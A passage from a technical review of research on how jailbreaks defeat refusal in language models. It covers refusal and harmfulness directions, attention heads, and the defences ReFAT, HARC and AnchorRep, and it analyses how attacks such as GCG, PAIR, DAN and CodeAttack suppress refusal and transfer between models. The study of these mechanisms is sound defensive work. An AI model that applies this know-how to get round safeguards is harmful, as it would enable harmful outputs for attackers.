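A common component can also matter in every attack even if the cutoff for compliance differs between attack types. Suppose a model has a refusal signal $x$, and it complies with role-play prompts when $x$ is below 3 but with code prompts only when $x$ is below 1. A probe trained on role-play prompts learns the cutoff 3. Given ten code prompts, three with $x$ = 0.5 and seven with $x$ = 2, the probe predicts that all ten will succeed. Only three do, so its accuracy is 30%, which is worse than guessing. Yet adding 3 to $x$ would stop every attack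 of either type, and subtracting enough from $x$ would make the model comply with any of them. With dozens of formats, the cutoff may vary irregularly, so a non-linear probe would fit the boundary better than a linear one.

In this example, the jailbreaks share one linear component, whose effect depends non-linearly on the attack. Interventions along that component would produce results like those of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, and probes would fail on new attacks, as Kirch and colleagues found. Neither study rules this out. Kirch and colleagues say that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

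The two studies also used different models. Vicuna and MPT are older and easier to attack. In the probe study, half the methods succeeded no more than 4% of the time on Gemma and the two Llama models. Attacks on a weakly defended model may all look alike because even a small effect of almost any kind is enough to jailbreak it.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then act on that recognition, and an attack could interfere with either step. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. They also found that the harmfulness direction may vary between types of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. In their experiments, some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's harmfulness signal remained strong. In Qwen2, a classifier based on that signal still flagged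 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced how a model's harm signal affects its refusal signal. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, and many of those features have a recognisable meaning. For each of seven categories of harm, the team identified a small set of features that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled the features that appeared in all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

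Pushing the harm features to strongly negative values lowered activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of a hundred times as many features lowered it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. So recognising harm seems to drive refusal, and an attack that hides the harm should reduce refusal without directly changing the refusal mechanism.

Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They had GPT-4o turn these back into openly harmful requests and kept the cases where the model being studied refused the open version. The table shows the percentage by which activity was lower with the disguised version.

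| | Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | Harm features, successful jailbreaks | Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | Harm features, failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73 | 49 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The difference in refusal features between successful and failed jailbreaks is partly another measure of whether the jailbreak worked, as suffix push is. Disguised requests jailbroke both models about 70% of the time, but they weakened the harm features by half in Gemma and hardly at all in Llama. The same kind of attack may therefore work in different ways on different models. The comparison is rough, because the two models have different autoencoders and the team considered only features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal.

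Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compared types of attack in *HARC*, a paper that mainly proposes a defence. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the template. On Llama 3.1 8B, three successful attacks affected these signals differently. DAN, which gives the model a persona without rules, left the harmfulness signal high but lowered the refusal signal. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, left both signals near their level for harmless prompts.

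PAIR does not fit the idea that jailbreaks suppress refusal, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. The introduction to *HARC* nevertheless states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The use of a late layer may partly explain the PAIR result. Chua and colleagues show the signals at layer 27 of 32, which is in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues excluded that fifth when they chose their refusal directions. But the signatures were similar across a wider band of layers.

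PAIR also lowered the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rewritten requests resemble educational material. Prompt style could also explain the drop, since the harmful and harmless examples used to derive the direction came from two different collections.

The pattern was less clear on Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack again looked like a harmless prompt, but DAN and PAIR had moderate to high levels of both signals. During the answer, both signals were strong for DAN and PAIR on both models. A model's harmfulness signal can therefore be weak before the answer and strong during it. Among five model families, Llama and Gemma showed the clearest separation between harmfulness and refusal before the answer.

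### What attacks do to individual attention heads

Activations sum the outputs of many components, so two attacks could lower the same signal by affecting different components. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues examined components in five models under seven attacks. They calculated how much each attention head's output directly favours a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". In each model, a few heads in the later layers stood out, some favouring refusal on harmful requests and others favouring agreement on harmless ones.

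The table gives the activity of the refusal heads under each attack, as a percentage of their activity on plain harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (suffix) | 100 | 85 | 85 | 99 | 73 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 100 | 99 | 91 | 69 | 99 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 76 | 66 | 83 | 65 | 61 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 28 | 16 | 87 | 100 | 67 |
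| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 10 | 70 | 11 | 76 | 71 |
| ReNeLLM (rewording within a task) | 38 | 4 | 35 | 100 | 29 |
| CodeChameleon (code) | 48 | 27 | 43 | 100 | 87 |
| No attack, harmless requests | −8 | 6 | 56 | 43 | 11 |

He et al. write that every attack suppresses the refusal heads and strengthens the agreement heads, but in their own figures the refusal heads stayed within 5% of their normal level in eight of the 35 combinations of attack and model. PAIR barely affected the refusal heads in four of the five models, which fits the active refusal signal that Chua et al. found with PAIR on a different Llama model.

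The attacks also combined the two effects differently. On Llama 2 7B, GCG did not weaken the refusal head but raised the agreement head from about zero to 98% of its level on harmless requests. GPTFuzz mainly weakened refusal, cutting the refusal head to 28% while the agreement head rose only to 7%. DeepInception both weakened refusal and raised agreement. GCG did weaken refusal at one MLP block in the same model. Its lack of effect on the refusal head differs from what Arditi and colleagues found on a small Qwen model, where the single suffix they studied reduced the output of the main refusal heads.

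He and colleagues trained a probe on the model's overall activation to distinguish harmless from harmful requests. Across individual prompts, the more a jailbreak shifted the heads, the more harmless the probe rated the prompt, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. These correlations don't show which change caused the other. A head's direct contribution to "Sorry" also doesn't prove that refusal depends on that head. The refusal head is a poor marker of refusal in Llama 3 8B, where it was more than half as active on harmless requests as on harmful ones.

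Timing explains some of the exceptions. The team found that some prompts make a model open with an apology and then answer anyway. With an AutoDAN prompt on Llama 2 7B, for example, the refusal head was active during the apology and weakened before the model began to help. PAIR prompts on that model often kept refusal words likely up to the last layer, so they probably worked in a similar way. A measurement taken just before the first word of the response would miss this later suppression of refusal.

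Rewriting attacks also stood out in *NeuroBreak* (2025), which describes a visual tool for tracing jailbreaks through a model's neurons. An expert who used the tool saw some attack families exploit a common failure path, while rewritten instructions took a different, less conspicuous one. This is one person's reading of the tool's charts, but it agrees with the results for PAIR.

### How far "jailbreaks suppress refusal" holds

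Most attacks on most of these models lower some measure of refusal before the answer begins. In the attention-head study, the refusal heads lost more than 5% of their activity in 27 of 35 combinations of attack and model, and the feature study found a large drop in both models. PAIR and several attacks on Vicuna 7B are exceptions, at least in the components that researchers measured and at the time they measured them.

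Where the statement holds, the effect can have more than one cause. The DAN result on Llama 3.1 suggests that the model detected the harm but did not refuse. With CodeAttack, the model apparently failed to detect the harm, and even an intact refusal mechanism would produce little refusal signal in that case, as it does for a harmless request.

What transfer can show depends on the type of jailbreak. If DAN transfers between two models, they may share a similar weakness in the link between recognising harm and refusing. If CodeAttack transfers, both may be bad at recognising harm inside code, which is closer to the explanation based on general representations. Published transfer rates often combine these cases by pooling several types of attack. Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transfer much more often than ciphers. This is consistent with different types relying on different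 weaknesses, but it could also mean that some models can't read the cipher.

A single type of attack may affect different models differently. GPTFuzz reduced refusal-head activity to 16% on Llama 2 13B but only to 87% on Llama 3 8B, and the disguised requests weakened Gemma's harm features far more than Llama's. To use transfer as evidence, researchers would need to check that each prompt that succeeds on both models changes the harmfulness and refusal signals in the same way in both.

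## Defences used as tests of the refusal explanation

If jailbreaks work by suppressing a refusal signal, a model that learns to refuse without that signal should resist attacks that were not used in its training, including attacks developed on other models. A defence built on this idea therefore also tests whether jailbreaks work this way.

A fall in attack success isn't enough to confirm the refusal explanation, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 3, and an attack lowers the signal on a harmful request from 10 to 2. Training that lowers the cutoff to 1 will stop the attack without changing its effect on the signal. It will also make the model refuse harmless requests with a signal of 1.5. A fair test therefore has to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and compare the model with a control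 trained on the same data without the component being tested.

### Refusing with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first tried restoring the refusal signal during successful attacks of four kinds on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They reset each activation's component along the refusal direction to its average value for plain harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. The shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts this result, but the reset may simply have forced a refusal, as subtracting a jailbreak vector may do.

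Their defence, ReFAT, avoids this problem because it leaves activations alone once training is over. During training, the model sees 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a random share $q$ of the harmful examples, the program removes the refusal direction at every layer, and the model has to produce the refusal anyway. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, and a harmless request $x'$ with answer $y'$, training minimises the average of

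$$-\,q\log P(y\mid x,\ \text{direction removed})-(1-q)\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y'\mid x')$$

The direction shifts as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

The table compares ReFAT with the original models and two alternatives. "Refusal training" is the control, which uses the same data but doesn't remove the refusal direction. "Input noise" is continuous adversarial training, an earlier method that alters the model's input in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer and doesn't use the refusal direction. All figures are percentages. The last column covers 100 requests from the XSTest collection that sound dangerous but are harmless.

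| Model and training | Plain harmful requests | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten templates | Direction erased | Harmless requests not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| Input noise | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 3.4 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.6 |
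| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
| Input noise | 9.7 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 16.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemma, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 10.8 |
| Refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Input noise | 4.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
| ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

General caution doesn't explain ReFAT's advantage over the control. On Mistral, the two versions turned away the same share of harmless requests, yet suffixes worked 57.5% of the time on the control and 16.6% on ReFAT. On Llama 3 and Gemma, ReFAT was no better than the control at refusing plain harmful requests, but it was far better at refusing them under attack. (The training data included XSTest examples, so the last column probably flatters both versions.)

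The comparison with input noise is less favourable to the refusal explanation. Input noise stopped suffixes about as well as ReFAT did, without targeting the refusal direction. The resulting models still depended on that direction, since erasing it made them comply 36.5% to 67.2% of the time. They may resist suffixes because a suffix can no longer lower the refusal signal very far, while ReFAT models refuse even when the signal is low. If so, suffixes should lower the signal less in the input-noise models than in the originals, which would be easy to check.

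A version of ReFAT that removes a random direction would be another useful control, since any disturbance during training might make refusal more robust. Yu and colleagues have indirect evidence that removing a random direction would have less effect. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the refusal direction from the last few layers was close to the most effective at making the model prefer compliance. But directions from such late layers may do little more than block particular words.

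ReFAT cut PAIR's success on Llama 3 from 29.1% in the control to 11.5%. This is surprising because PAIR left the refusal signal high on the closely related Llama 3.1, so learning to refuse without that signal shouldn't help much. The defence may have worked because Yu and colleagues computed their direction at the last token of the user's turn. That direction is probably closer to what Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction, and PAIR does lower the harmfulness signal. If so, ReFAT partly teaches a model to refuse when the harm is less obvious, and its success supports a broader claim than that jailbreaks suppress refusal.

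These tests provide little evidence about transfer, because the team ran the automated attacks directly on each model. The closest thing to a transfer test is the fixed set of templates that people had written for other models. On Mistral, ordinary refusal training alone cut the templates' success rate from 72.9% to 15.3%, and also removing the refusal direction during training lowered it only to 6.5%. On Gemma, removing the direction made no difference. A direct test would apply suffixes made on other models to a ReFAT model and its control.

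ReFAT also shows that a model can learn to refuse without relying on the direction it used before. Training against attacks may change commercial models in a similar way, so newer ones could refuse through a different mechanism from the open models that researchers study.

### Tying harmfulness to refusal

HARC, the defence that Chua and colleagues propose, is meant for attacks that suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal and leave the other active. Training strengthens both signals on harmful requests so that either can lead to a refusal. Let $p_h$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_r$ the similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the penalty is

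$$\max(0,\,0.5-p_h)+\max(0,\,0.5-p_r)$$

With $p_h$ = 0.6 and $p_r$ = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is $\max(0,p_h)+\max(0,p_r)$, which pushes both signals down. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model often detects harm only after it starts writing. It also trains on ordinary refusals and penalises changes in how the model answers harmless requests.

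These formulas don't directly connect the two signals. Each term can reach zero on its own, so HARC could succeed by making the model better at separating harmful from harmless requests, without creating a new link between recognising harm and refusing. After training, however, the two directions were more alike in the layers HARC targeted.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their reported "attack success rate" is the judge's average rating on a five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that only gives a warning can score 0.25. The middle column for each model shows a control with the same training but no penalties on the two signals. PAP is an attack that rewrites requests to be persuasive.

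| | Llama, original | Llama, control | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, control | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| PAP | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| CodeAttack | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |

Averaged over the three attacks, the control achieved about 70% of HARC's improvement on Llama and half on Qwen. The remaining improvement is evidence that the penalties matter. Extra caution can't explain it, because HARC refused fewer harmless requests than the control did. On CoCoNot, a second set of harmless requests, the refusal rate rose slightly on Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell on Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%.

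Refusals of harmless requests rose more in larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the average score over four attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.06, but refusals of harmless CoCoNot requests rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen2.5 72B, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.15 and those refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Chua and colleagues report no uncoupled control at this size, so some of the improvement may come from a general increase in refusals.

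CodeAttack allows a more specific test. It leaves both signals near their harmless level before the answer begins, so HARC has little to strengthen there and should help less, as it did on the two small models. The model does detect some harm while it writes the answer, so penalties on the answer alone should work better against CodeAttack than penalties on the prompt alone. On Llama they did, with CodeAttack scoring 0.22 under answer penalties and 0.27 under prompt penalties, but on Qwen it scored 0.33 under answer penalties and 0.27 under prompt penalties. Preference optimization, which targets neither signal, lowered CodeAttack's score to 0.16 on Llama, but the model then refused 48.8% of the XSTest requests.

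The attack prompts came from published collections, so none were developed against the defended models, which makes this test closer to transfer than most of ReFAT's. But it measures protection only against attackers who don't adapt, and Chua and colleagues say they didn't test attacks designed with HARC in mind.

### Moving away from other models

AnchorRep tests a different explanation. Wertheizer and colleagues reasoned that if attacks transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways, making one model's representations less like those of others should stop the transfer. They used a measure of representation similarity called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For a set of prompts, each model yields a table of dot products between the activations of every pair of prompts. After centring these tables to get $K_A$ and $K_B$, the similarity is

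$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_AK_B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_AK_A)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_BK_B)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and the two models' activations can have different lengths.

Training lowers the CKA between the defended model and a frozen second model, the anchor, at the middle layer as both process prompts. It uses only 30 harmful prompts, none of which are attacks. Training also pushes activations on harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and keeps behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. For every model except Llama 3, it also includes example refusals.

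The table shows success rates for about 2,000 suffix attacks from 20 source models, after the team checked responses by hand. It also shows the share of requests refused on OR-Bench Hard, a set of 1,320 harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Attacks, before | Attacks, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
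| Mistral 7B | 36.0 | 1.1 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 50.1 | 56.3 |

Only Mistral had a high transfer rate before the defence, so the evidence for AnchorRep comes largely from one model. On a second benchmark, Mistral's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, while Qwen's rose from 5.4% to 6.4%. Defended models also produced fluent answers with no usable content, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading machine. These count as failed attacks in the hand check, but the model hasn't refused, so the defence may be making harmful answers unusable instead of restoring refusal.

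The team then retrained Mistral with one part of the method missing at a time and tested it on a smaller set of prompts:

| Version of Mistral | Transferred attacks that worked | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.5% | 0.28 | +4.4 points |
| No push away from the anchor | 0.0% | 0.58 | +32.4 points |
| No push towards refusal | 0.0% | 0.61 | +30.4 points |
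| No example refusals | 6.0% | 0.67 | +4.7 points |

Without the push away from the anchor, Mistral was twice as similar to the anchor on harmful prompts, yet no attacks transferred. Lower similarity is therefore not necessary to stop these attacks. However, this version also became much more cautious, which could by itself explain why no attacks transferred. The version trained without example refusals was about as cautious as the full method and let more attacks through. But it differed from the full method in both its similarity to the anchor and its training on refusals, and 17.7% of its answers to harmless requests were gibberish. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of similarity.

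Wertheizer and colleagues interpret the push as a way of keeping refusal from spreading to harmless requests. But the effect varied erratically with the strength of the push. Wrongful refusals rose by 32 points with no push, and by 76, 51, 4 and 49 points as the push got stronger. The team settled on its method after about 300 training runs, so the result at the chosen strength may partly reflect luck.

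There is also a mathematical reason to doubt how much effect the push has. The paper gives the number of prompts compared at each step as 8 to 16 in one place and 2 to 4 in another. With only two prompts, centring makes the two tables proportional, so CKA is exactly 1 for any pair of models and training can't lower it. The measured similarity did fall, so the push must have worked on at least some steps.

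New attacks made on the defended models succeeded much more often than the fixed ones. Suffixes made on the original Mistral worked on it 77% of the time and on the defended version 2% of the time. When the team ran a new suffix search on each version, the success rate was 76% on the original and 40% on the defended one. Most of the protection against the old suffixes therefore came from changes that made those particular strings fail, and much of the underlying weakness remained. The old suffixes barely transferred even though the two versions differ by only 600 training steps. That makes them a closer pair than the two Llama 2 models between which Meade and colleagues saw transfer fail.

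## Experiments on similarity between models

Wertheizer and colleagues tried to block transfer by making one model less like others, but their tests couldn't isolate the effect of similarity. Angell and colleagues measured how similar 20 open models were and checked whether the same jailbreaks worked on the more similar ones. They then trained three models to be more like a model from another family. Very similar models tended to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and transfer rose after the training. The team concluded that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent inputs in general. Similarity helps to predict transfer, but the models were alike in more than their representations.

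### Do models converge?

The experiments build on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that more capable models converge on a common statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data and whether they process text or images. If the hypothesis holds, a jailbreak that exploits a flaw in this representation should work on many models, however their developers trained them to refuse.

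The evidence for convergence depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself inflate similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, these measures include CKA, which Wertheizer and colleagues used. Agreement about neighbours remained after the correction, meaning that models tend to agree on which inputs are most alike but not on how far apart they are.

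Angell and colleagues measured similarity by comparing neighbours, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to their work. But the shared-features claim requires a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's, and two models can have identical lists of neighbours even when no such map exists. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the models' refusal directions correspond.

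### Counting common neighbours

The measure is called mutual nearest neighbours. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and recorded each model's activation at the last token of the chat template, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt they then listed the $k$ = 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each entry in a list is a link from one prompt to another. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links for models A and B, their similarity is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

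$$S(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

In an invented example with four prompts and $k$ = 1, model A's activations have two numbers and model B's have one.

| Prompt | Activation in A | Nearest in A | Activation in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe | (0, 0) | Soup recipe | 0 | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | (0, 1) | Pasta recipe | 1 | Pasta recipe |
| Addition problem | (5, 1) | Python function | 2.5 | Soup recipe |
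| Python function | (5, 0) | Addition problem | 5 | Addition problem |

Each model has four links. Three links appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The calculation never compares an activation in A with one in B, so the two models' activations can have different lengths. Multiplying all of B's activations by ten would not change the similarity.

Two unrelated models would score about 0.005, because two random draws of 100 neighbours from the other 9,999 prompts would have about one prompt in common (100 × 100 / 9,999) out of about 199 distinct prompts. The team rarely saw a score above 0.5. At a score of 0.5, two models agree on about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, since a score of $S$ means they share a fraction $2S/(1+S)$ of them.

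These scores mean little outside the study because they depend on $k$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of prompts, because every prompt is then a neighbour of every other. Huh and colleagues used $k$ = 10.

Angell and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one that best predicted transfer, which makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer fixed in advance. The chosen layer is late in the model, at the edge of the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their search. The measurement is also taken at the token where the model is about to write its first word. Two models could therefore score as similar partly because they would begin their answers in the same way.

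### Twenty models and 10,329 jailbreaks

The team tested seven Llama 3 models, seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They took the jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, which has 33 types of attack, and applied each type to 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, giving about two million answers, which GPT-4o-mini graded from 0 to 1 by the StrongREJECT criteria.

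The team collected ten answers per prompt, more than most jailbreak studies do. The extra answers mattered because, on nearly a fifth of the prompts, the grades for a single prompt ranged from 0 to 1. The team defined a prompt's strength as the average of its ten grades and its success as the highest of them.

Because the attacks were ready-made, "source" in this part of the study means the model whose results serve to predict another's, not the model on which someone developed the attack. The question is whether the prompts that are strong on model A are the ones that succeed on model B.

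To measure this, Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as a success on B if its best answer scored at least 0.5, and computed a statistic called AUROC. Take one random prompt $p$ that succeeded on B and one random prompt $q$ that failed. If $\mu_A$ is strength on A, then

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(\mu_A(p)>\mu_A(q)\big)$$

with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that results on A say nothing about B, and 1 means that every prompt that succeeded on B was stronger on A than every prompt that failed. For example, suppose two prompts succeeded on B and had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on A, while two failed and had strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible comparisons, only 0.4 against 0.6 goes the wrong way, so the AUROC is 0.75.

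AUROC depends only on the order of the prompts, so B being easy to jailbreak doesn't by itself raise it. This is an advantage over the transfer rates from the agent competitions, which depend heavily on the target's robustness. However, AUROC doesn't measure how often jailbreaks transfer. Two models can rank the prompts almost identically even if most of the prompts that work on one fail on the other. The best-of-ten rule also sets a low bar for success, since a jailbreak that works on 7% of tries passes about half the time.

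### What similarity predicted

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions for each pair of models and plotted it against similarity. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity had a high one, so models don't need similar representations to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation was much tighter and nearly linear.

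In the retitled conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) write that similarity and attack strength "systematically shape transfer". In a seminar on that version, Angell (2026) said more cautiously that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for something else.

The plot contains less independent evidence than it appears to. The paper's 380 pairs are only 190 distinct pairs, because each is counted once in each direction and both the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same either way. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, which makes 15 pairs, and three of those six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The straight line may be largely due to the resemblance between those three.

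The overall correlation is hard to interpret because 57 of the 190 pairs come from the same family. Angell showed that pairs from different families were less similar, and said this was expected because models in a family may share training data or be distilled from one another. They often share a chat template and safety training too. Any of these could make two models vulnerable to the same prompts and also raise their similarity score. If representations themselves matter, similarity should still correlate with shared vulnerability among the 133 pairs from different families, so a separate correlation for those pairs would be a better test than the overall one.

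Some prompts also work better than others on almost every model, which raises the AUROC for every pair. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline agreement in 150 small models that had all received the same safety training. The rates at which each jailbreak prompt avoided refusal had a correlation of 0.984 between two models built on the same pretraining run, and still 0.779 between models from separate runs on different data.

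Part of that 0.779 comes from attack templates and requests that affect all the models alike. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. The gap between models from the same run and models that shared only their data then widened from 0.210 to 0.525. This means much of the agreement between separate runs came from the common ranking of templates and requests, and relatively little from particular combinations that both models were weak against. The 20-model study applies every attack type to every request, so the same correction is possible there. It would show whether similar models share particular weaknesses or only the same overall ranking of attacks.

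The strong transfer between similar models was measured with 33 attack types, only a few of which use suffixes. The prompts were a fixed set, mostly handwritten, so they couldn't overfit to a source model the way a suffix newly optimized on that model can. This may explain the apparent conflict with Meade and colleagues' study, where attacks failed to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2.

### Making one model more like another

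The team tried to change similarity directly, because a correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer. They distilled teacher models into student models from other families: Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B.

The team trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. Fine-tuning on harmless answers alone would have destroyed the student's safety training, so they added 5,120 refusals that the student had generated before distillation. The team gave the teacher no harmful requests during this process.

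Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. The Gemma teacher and its Qwen student had the largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 in 100 neighbours to sharing 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

The team measured transfer from the student to the teacher, first with the fixed set of jailbreaks. They selected the prompts whose strength on the student was above a threshold $\tau$, between 0.5 and 0.9, and averaged their success on the teacher. If $P_\tau$ is the set of selected prompts and $\delta_B(p)$ is the highest grade that prompt $p$ receives on the teacher, the score is

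$$T_\tau=\frac{1}{|P_\tau|}\sum_{p\in P_\tau}\delta_B(p)$$

This score rose in all three pairs and at every threshold, though Angell described the rise as "a little bit marginal". The increase was largest for the pair with the biggest models.

Under the formula, this increase came from a change in which prompts counted as strong, which depends on the student. Distillation didn't change the prompts or the teacher, so every jailbreak worked exactly as well on the teacher as before. The distilled student better predicted which attacks work on the teacher, which is useful to an attacker but isn't the same as an attack transferring better.

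Distillation can raise the transfer score by passing on one of the teacher's strengths, even if the two models gain no new weakness in common. In the study, AIM, a handwritten attack that gives the model the persona of an amoral chatbot, had a strength of almost 0.9 on the original Qwen2.5 7B but worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen resisted AIM much better. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 prompts were strong on Qwen at first, and that the 300 that used AIM averaged 0.1 on Llama and the other 700 averaged 0.6. The transfer score would be 0.45. If the distilled Qwen refused all the AIM prompts and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 0.6, because the prompts that transferred poorly would no longer be counted.

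The second transfer test avoids part of this problem because it used new attacks. The team ran a suffix search on each student before and after distillation, then tried the suffixes on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled student transferred better in all three pairs, at every strength threshold. Angell called the gain marginal for the smallest pair and reported a relative gain of almost 50% or more for the others. This is the study's best evidence that making models more alike increases transfer in the ordinary sense, where attacks developed on one model are tried on another.

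Experiments that train a student model on a teacher's answers leave open which kind of similarity matters for transfer, because the training changes the student's tone, opening words and willingness to help along with its representations. Similar behaviour alone could increase transfer, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves for a simple case that identical behaviour is enough, even when representations differ.

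The team measured similarity on the first 10,000 Alpaca instructions, which were also among the 52,000 used for distillation, so the student had already trained on the teacher's answers to those prompts. The comparison also used activations from just before the answers begin. Some of the rise in similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 may therefore reflect imitation of the teacher's opening words on familiar prompts, and the scores can't separate this from other causes. Using new prompts and an earlier token would give a cleaner measurement.

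The timing doesn't fit a simple causal link between similarity and transfer either. Similarity levelled off well before the end of training, but the transfer curves had a different shape. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. If they are right, the single-layer similarity they raised isn't quite what controls transfer.

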